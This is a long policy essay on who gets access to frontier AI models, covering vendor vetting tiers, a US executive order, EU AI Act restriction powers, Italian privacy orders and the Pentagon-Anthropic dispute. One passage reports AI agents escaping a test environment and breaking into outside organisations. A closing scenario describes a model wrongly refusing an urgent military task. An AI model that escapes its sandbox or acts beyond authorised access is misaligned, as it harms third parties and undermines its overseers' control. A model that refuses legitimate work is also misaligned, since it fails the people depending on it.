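The contractor worked for Anthropic rather than a Glasswing member, so the report doesn't show that Anthropic chose the wrong members. It does show that you can learn little from a list of approved organisations about the people who can reach a model. A member could pass every check and still employ someone who shares a login. With around 200 organisations in the programme, thousands of people might have access, and Anthropic would have to rely on employers to vet most of them.

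Background checks might not have stopped the contractor either, since the contractor seems to have had a legitimate reason to be in the vendor's systems. Restrictions on devices, networks and the number of users address this risk more directly. Anthropic now requires several such restrictions from organisations that want its more permissive settings.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic also runs a programme that security professionals can apply to join. It originally had a single level of access and did not include Mythos. In October 2026 Anthropic divided it into three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos models with safeguards suited to the tier. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the following rules.

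| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
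| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide a legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. They must also attest to security controls, which for the upper two tiers include company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Anthropic therefore leaves much of the vetting of individuals to their employers and takes the employers' word that they have done it.

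The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. An established testing firm needs only one recognised credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without one must be at least a year old, advertise its services publicly, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house team must provide evidence of its own skill and proof of the company's wider security programme, such as a security certificate or a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws.

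Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do in the tier below. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Under another version of the help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), existing Glasswing members belong to this tier and do not need new approval to use current models.

That version also lists reasons for refusal, some of which an applicant can't do much about. Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates and the risk that someone will divert the model's abilities or that a third party could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. A security firm with excellent credentials could still be refused because of its government or its clients.

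A refused applicant keeps access to Anthropic's public models and may reapply after seven days. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw an admitted user's access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. It may also remove users who use the programme to serve customers without separate approval. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its tier's user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic sets out no notice period for removal and no appeal to an independent reviewer.

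Approval can be quick at the lower end. Before the tiers existed, a researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) reported being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved that afternoon. The researcher suspected that published work tied to a particular organisation had secured the approval. This is one person's guess, but it matches the kind of evidence Anthropic now requests for Red Team Access.

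### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI started with a more open policy. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify their identity automatically to get fewer refusals on security work. Organisations that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

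In April, shortly after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI began expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse software without its source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued against having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. But it initially limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

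By November the scheme had become part of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity product suite, and looked much more like Anthropic's. Daybreak Blue is open to organisations and to individuals aged 18 or over. Individuals have to verify their identity, and OpenAI also mentions hardware security keys among their account requirements. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations, though a few individuals may have it as an exception. Other individuals can't apply.

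OpenAI asks organisations about their security capabilities and the work they want to do. Its criteria include identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". To apply the last criterion, OpenAI has to judge whose security work matters most, which seems much the same as deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves.

Newer models have tighter rules. Blue users encounter fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but on GPT-6 Astra they have the same safeguards as the public unless they work in an organisation that also has Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval, and an administrator or user must also switch Red on for the request. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, requires separate approval on top of Red. An independent researcher can therefore pass OpenAI's checks and still face the same safeguards as the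 public on Astra.

OpenAI tells approved users to stay within the agreed scope, follow its policy on cyber abuse and not resell or share their access. Its main Daybreak help page gives no procedure for removing a user or appealing a removal, although users can ask support staff about defensive requests that OpenAI unexpectedly blocked. Approved customers can also lose access to a model because OpenAI retires it. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 and has told customers to move to the most capable security model available to them.

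### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a formal role in choosing early users. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order's full text is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

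The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to select those partners.

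The 30 days come before the limited release to partners, so the public would wait longer. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access to the model. It states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Another clause, standard in such orders, states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company left out of the early group could not use the order to challenge its exclusion.

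Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order is voluntary in form but builds "significant institutional architecture" for reviewing models before release. How voluntary the order is in practice depends on what happens to developers that refuse to take part.

### GPT-5.6 and approval customer by customer

OpenAI faced that question before the framework existed. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, after agreeing to a government request to delay the public launch. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the group included around 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name.

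OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff more bluntly in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The memo is described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays reporting by The Information. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives the same account.

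OpenAI's executives could not explain how officials made these decisions. They told WIRED (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*) that the company sent the government a list and received feedback. No one published criteria, asked customers for particular evidence or described an appeal process. A rejected company might never have learned that OpenAI had proposed it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models in the release, did not reach the highest risk level in OpenAI's framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete exploit on its own. But it was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while using about a third as much output, which may help explain the government's concern.

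OpenAI could formally have refused the request, but a developer that ignored it had good reason to fear an export-control letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier, called Altman. According to The Decoder, he warned OpenAI not to proceed without approval from more agencies, even though it had already shared its plans with senior officials. OpenAI's executives said the promised voluntary framework did not yet exist.

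Cooperation brought a fairly quick release. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it. Most customers had waited 13 days. OpenAI still objected to making this process the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and international partners.

### Who benefits and who is left out

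The best evidence that defenders have a head start comes from Glasswing. Anthropic says the first 50 or so members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June. Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it before an attacker exploits it, and Anthropic acknowledges that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws has become the bottleneck. The head start may also be short, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

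Vetting should also make users more accountable, because the developer knows who they are and can investigate suspicious activity. Anthropic normally requires members of its verification programme to let it retain their data for this purpose, but organisations that are already exempt from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption. On Amazon Bedrock, which does not yet support human review of safety flags, only these exempt organisations can join. Anthropic presumably has grounds to trust them, but it may know less about their use of the model than about an independent researcher's use on an ordinary paid plan.

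The complaint that vetting favours established firms is largely justified. Glasswing's first members included some of the world's largest technology companies, several of which sell security products, and a start-up competing with them had no equivalent access. Under the rules for Red Team Access, a small testing firm has to do more to qualify than one with a recognised credential. Criminals can more easily set up a new firm with no record, which is a reason for stricter checks, but those checks also put honest new firms at a disadvantage.

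Anthropic replies that large vendors protect everyone who uses their software. It also lets approved security firms use Claude on a customer's behalf, as long as the customer receives only finished work and never prompts the model. A rural hospital could benefit this way without passing any checks itself. The executive order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

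These replies work better for people who need protection than for independent researchers, who need the model itself to do their work. Anthropic's Defense Access opened recent Mythos models to individuals in October, but neither Anthropic's Red Team Access nor OpenAI's Daybreak Red accepts individual applications.

Organisations in smaller countries have an additional problem. Glasswing reached more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world, and the US government takes part in every review for Anthropic's top tier. Anthropic says it wants to expand much further abroad. It is reasonably concerned that a government might force a local company to hand over access, and evidence about that company's conduct cannot remove this concern. But Anthropic has not published which countries it considers too risky, so organisations in those countries have to apply to find out.

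The most serious objection to the GPT-5.6 process is that officials could use secret approvals to reward friends or punish critics, though no evidence has emerged that they did. The government can know things that a developer doesn't, as its suspicions about the South Korean telecoms company with access to Mythos suggest. That is a good reason to let officials object to particular customers and explain why, at least in confidence to the developer, but a much weaker reason to make every customer wait for their approval.

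## European powers to restrict a model, and US proposals

The June order against Anthropic relied on export law, which depends on who receives a technology. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 was written specifically for AI. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, have a general-purpose model restricted or taken off the European market. The Commission would base its case on the model's risks or the developer's conduct, regardless of the users' nationality.

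General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks. The Act places the strictest duties on developers of the most capable models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". Article 55 requires these developers to assess and reduce such risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents.

### From a question to a recall

The European Commission works through its AI Office, which prefers to hold informal technical talks with developers before using formal powers. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as a "first tool of choice".

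The mildest formal power is a request for information. *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, lets officials demand the documentation a developer must keep and anything else they need to assess compliance. They must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

If the answers are insufficient, or officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model under *Article 92*. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may appoint independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to request the model weights and the same access as the developer's own employees. They can also make the developer turn off logging that would record their tests.

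Article 93 gives the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems rather than models, but the definitions suggest how the two differ. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also involves retrieving or disabling copies that customers already have. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, both would probably mean blocking European users. A recall could do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

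The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission uses Article 93. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the developer does not keep the commitment.

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can then see the evidence, although only its outside lawyers and experts may read some confidential documents.

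A developer also has rights when the Commission restricts its model. Mishcon's *Article 94*, a law firm's copy of the provision, refers for these rights to Article 18 of an older EU law on product safety, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Under Article 18, officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. They must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. In urgent cases they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

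The EU's Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act, according to Mishcon's *Recital 169*. The court can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Going to court does not automatically suspend a decision, so a developer that wants its model back before the court rules must ask a judge for interim relief.

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation adds a faster route. The Commission can order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case that might lead to a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence shows one at first sight.

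A developer could challenge this power. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines, and neither mentions keeping a model off the market. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows restrictions and that the regulation only provides for urgent ones. No court has settled the point. It is also unclear how the Commission would punish a developer that ignored an interim measure, because Article 101 lists disobeying an Article 93 request as grounds for a fine but doesn't list disobeying an interim measure.

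The powers in Articles 91 to 93 and the fines in Article 101 have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers' duties began a year earlier, but Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* notes that models on the market by then have until 2027 to comply. The implementing regulation, including the interim power, entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

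### The Commission's first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents developers in dealings with the office.

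One set of requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The title is misleading because Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to answer, while recipients of a "simple" request about certain AI systems need not.

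The AI Office then faced a harder case after two incidents in the summer. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude had broken into three outside organisations during security tests, after a testing partner's mistake gave it real internet access. In September, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of restricting or recalling models in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays the German outlet Heise. He said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control.

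The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its new powers, the Commission had not announced a restriction on any model.

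Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins. It exempts some research done before a product goes on sale, and both companies were testing their models when the break-ins happened. But Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, so officials could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess those risks. If the exemption applies, the Commission would have trouble using its strongest powers against a dangerous model that is not yet on sale.

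### Italy's data-protection orders

Italy had already shown that a European regulator could use privacy law to cut off a chatbot much faster. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. A chatbot can hardly operate without processing what its users type, so an order restricting that processing can take the whole service offline.

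The Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, announced such an order against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. It also cited a recent data breach and inaccurate answers about real people. The order took effect immediately and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done in response.

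The Garante had banned the processing of data from people in Italy, not the model. OpenAI complied by blocking users in Italy, and refunded Italian subscribers. In April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI added privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and a question about age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block. The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI challenged in court.

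The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days after the block began and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose, so output may have recovered because programmers regained access to ChatGPT, not because they learned to work without it.

The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the Chinese company what personal data the company collected, on what legal basis, and whether the data was stored in China, and gave it 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

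DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's app stores, but some people in Italy could still reach the website. OpenAI had regained access by accepting the Garante's conditions. A company that denies the regulator's authority can't regain access that way, and the Garante announced no comparable settlement with DeepSeek in the following months. When a company won't cooperate, the regulator depends more on app stores and internet providers.

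The Garante could act alone partly because neither company had an EU headquarters at the time. Under the GDPR, a company with an EU headquarters normally deals with the privacy authority of the country where that headquarters is located, and OpenAI has since established itself in Ireland. Privacy law can stop a service from misusing personal data, but it offers little protection against many other AI dangers, such as a model that helps a user write malware.

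### Proposals for a US authority

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office with power to take a model off the market. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to the Senate an agency that would license the development of models above a certain level of capability and could "take that license away". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a narrower proposal in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to join a testing programme at the Energy Department, and would fine those that released a model without doing so at least $1 million a day.

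Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed an agency modelled on aviation safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft design before airlines can use it and can ground it later. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The FAA grounded about 171 similar aircraft the next day, and on 24 January it approved an inspection procedure that let them return to service.

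Emergency FAA orders can also be appealed unusually quickly. When the FAA suspends or revokes a certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to decide whether there is an emergency. The board must rule on that question within five days and on the full appeal within 60.

The comparison with aviation is limited because developers and officials have no agreed standard for how resistant to jailbreaks a model must be. Engineers broadly agree on what makes an aircraft airworthy, and the FAA could tell airlines exactly which part to inspect. An AI agency would have to write its standards while applying them, so its early decisions would depend heavily on the judgement of whoever ran it.

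Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on financial self-regulation. The main American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that almost every securities brokerage dealing with the public must join. FINRA writes rules, inspects members and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves the rules and hears appeals.

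An industry body could probably hire technical experts and update its rules more easily than a government agency. But a handful of developers train the most advanced models, and they would be judging their competitors. They might be lenient with one another or write rules that new firms could not afford to meet. Amodei and Hassabis both run companies that their proposed systems would cover, which is a reason to look closely at who would control the standards.

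The courts also limit how fast a private regulator can remove a member. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably forbids a private body from expelling a member without government review. A private AI regulator might therefore need a government official's approval to shut down a model over a weekend.

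### A safeguard failure found on a Friday

Suppose a researcher shows the AI Office a jailbreak that makes a leading model write working attack code. The developer runs the model on its own servers and sells it across Europe. Officials have four ways to get the model restricted.

| Route | What the Commission needs | Earliest restriction | Developer's chance to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary withdrawal | The developer's agreement | Friday | Free to refuse |
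| Interim order | Urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement | No minimum wait | May come afterwards |
| Urgent Article 93 request | Grounds for a restriction, and urgency that rules out a prior hearing | No minimum wait | Comes afterwards |
| Ordinary Article 93 request | Grounds for a restriction | About 17 days | At least 10 working days beforehand |

The figure of 17 days depends on the Commission sending its grounds to the developer that same Friday. The ten working days would then start on Monday and end on the Friday of the following week, so the restriction would probably come the Monday after that. The entire US ban on Fable 5 lasted about 17 days.

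An emergency decision could come much sooner, but officials might not have the evidence ready. A jailbreak alone doesn't prove an infringement, since a developer might have tested its model carefully and still missed the flaw. For an interim order, officials would have to link the jailbreak to a breach of duty, such as a poor risk assessment. Article 93 doesn't expressly require an infringement before a restriction, but the Act's preamble presents the power as a way to enforce developers' obligations. A developer could therefore argue that a restriction also requires a link to a breach.

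Officials should also find out over the weekend whether weaker models can do the same thing, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. If they can, a two-week hearing would add little risk. If they can't, and the method is already public, waiting two weeks could be dangerous, so there is a good argument for restricting the model before the hearing, ideally by blocking only the dangerous type of request.

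The European rules would still give the developer more protection than Anthropic had in June. Officials would have to state their exact grounds and hear the company "promptly" afterwards. But the rules don't say how many days that allows, the Commission would review its own decision, and a court might take weeks to consider interim relief. Customers would have even less protection, because only the developer has a right to a hearing. A hospital that relied on the model could lose access without anyone having considered the effect on patients.

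The emergency appeal used in aviation is a better answer to this problem than a long hearing before the order. Under a similar rule for AI, the Commission could restrict the model on Friday, the developer could appeal by Sunday, and an independent board would decide by the next Friday whether the emergency was real. A mistaken order would still disrupt the developer and its customers for a week. To limit that harm, the board would need its own technical staff and immediate access to the model, since it could hardly judge a jailbreak in five days from the two sides' descriptions alone.

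## The Pentagon, Anthropic and control of a deployed model

Governments that buy AI can worry about losing access to it, like other customers. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Such a designation bars a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. Officials said they feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. To remove that risk, the department began cutting off its own and its contractors' access to Claude. Anthropic challenged the decision in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

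### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

Much of the detail comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin reviewed emails between the Pentagon and Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work that Anthropic supplied through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review.

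Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic argued that a promise to obey the law offered too little protection against surveillance, because existing law was not written to address what AI made possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

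Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

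At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which concerns national-security systems, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and extended the ban to defence contracts.

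### Switching off, contract terms and training

The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Amodei. In it, he conflated three ways a supplier might control a model: switching it off remotely, restricting its use by contract, and training it to refuse certain requests.

The most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could do neither, because it has no access to the copy installed on Pentagon systems. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Axios' *Anthropic* describes an April filing in which the company said that it had no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model.

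The government never explained how a remote shutdown would work, and it gradually dropped the claim. On 17 March Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They also abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account of the Washington case by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

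The two exclusions were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on an installed model. But a disagreement about what the contract permits can still cause trouble during an operation.

The Pentagon had two examples of this. In a comment to a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the exclusions. Lin correctly regarded this as an offer to relax the rules, but it would have worked poorly in combat, when officers might not have time to call a supplier and wait for an answer.

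Training is the only one of the three controls that works inside a network with no outside connection. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, that behavior is stored in the weights and remains wherever the customer installs them. In the best-documented example in the case, a fairly mild one, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic then worked with it and its partners to fix the problem.

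The Pentagon's remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behaviour into a future model. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model with prompts that resemble its intended uses, and that the Pentagon decides when to install it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas partly answered this at the appeal hearing in May, saying that the military would need a new model within three months and that it would be "totally different" from the current one. If the Pentagon kept a model it trusted, that model would soon be out of date.

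### Two laws and two judgments

Lin decided the section 3252 case on 27 August. The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction over FASCSA challenges, decided the other case by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
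| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Less intrusive measures | Hegseth did not properly consider them | Hegseth could reasonably reject them |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No link between speech and ban |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system. Lin held that Congress had covert attacks in mind, such as malicious code hidden in a component. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in a negotiation. In her view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking difficult questions or insisting on particular terms.

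She also found that Hegseth had skipped legally required steps. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to congressional committees did not discuss this. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth relied instead on Michael, who was not a neutral assessor because he was negotiating with the company.

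FASCSA uses similar language but ends its list with "extract data, or otherwise manipulate". Much of the Washington case depended on the word "manipulate", which Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". That meaning implies no ill will, so the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes these passages. It is a critical commentary by a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

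On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. According to MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that a general phrase at the end of a list should take its meaning from the words before it, which here include "sabotage" and "maliciously". She concluded that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

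The majority's textual argument is reasonable, because Congress wrote "any person" where it had earlier written "an adversary". But every developer manipulates its own model in the dictionary sense of "manipulate", since training gives a model its behaviour. On that reading, the definition excludes almost no one, and any real limit has to come from elsewhere in the law. FASCSA has other limits, including a requirement that less intrusive measures not be reasonably available. The court applied this requirement leniently, accepting that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, which would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

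The laws are worded differently, so both courts could be right about what the laws mean. Katsas acknowledged that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. The judges' views on the Constitution are harder to reconcile, because the judges drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events.

### Retaliation and notice

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. Her best evidence came from the officials' own words. Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Nobody in the government had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides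 were "very close", which he probably would not have done if he had expected sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and the ban. The Pentagon had worked with the company through years of its public statements about AI safety, and removed it only after it refused a contract term. The timeline partly supports the court's finding. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract. If Anthropic had signed, Hegseth would probably not have designated it that week.

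Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency also had to stop, or why a defence contractor could not use Claude for work unrelated to the military. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order against "any commercial activity". The breadth of these orders strongly suggests punishment, and it was central to Lin's reasoning. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower FASCSA designation, which may partly explain why its judges saw an ordinary contract dispute.

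The courts also disagreed about notice. Anthropic had 30 days after the designation to appeal to the Pentagon, and FASCSA gives a company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). But Anthropic learned the factual basis for the section 3252 designation only after it had sued, and it had no chance to respond before the government acted. Lin held that it should have had that chance. The company could then have corrected the mistaken belief that it could access a deployed model.

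The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had to act quickly, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute. That urgency is somewhat hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's plans. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic pointed out that the department required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it.

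### Depending on a model that may refuse

Suppose an air-defence crew uses Claude to sort incoming drones by the danger they pose. During an attack, the model misclassifies a routine request as autonomous warfare and refuses it. The crew might have seconds to find another way to sort the drones. Testers can't try every situation, and they can't fully inspect what causes a model to refuse. A new version might also refuse requests that the old one accepted.

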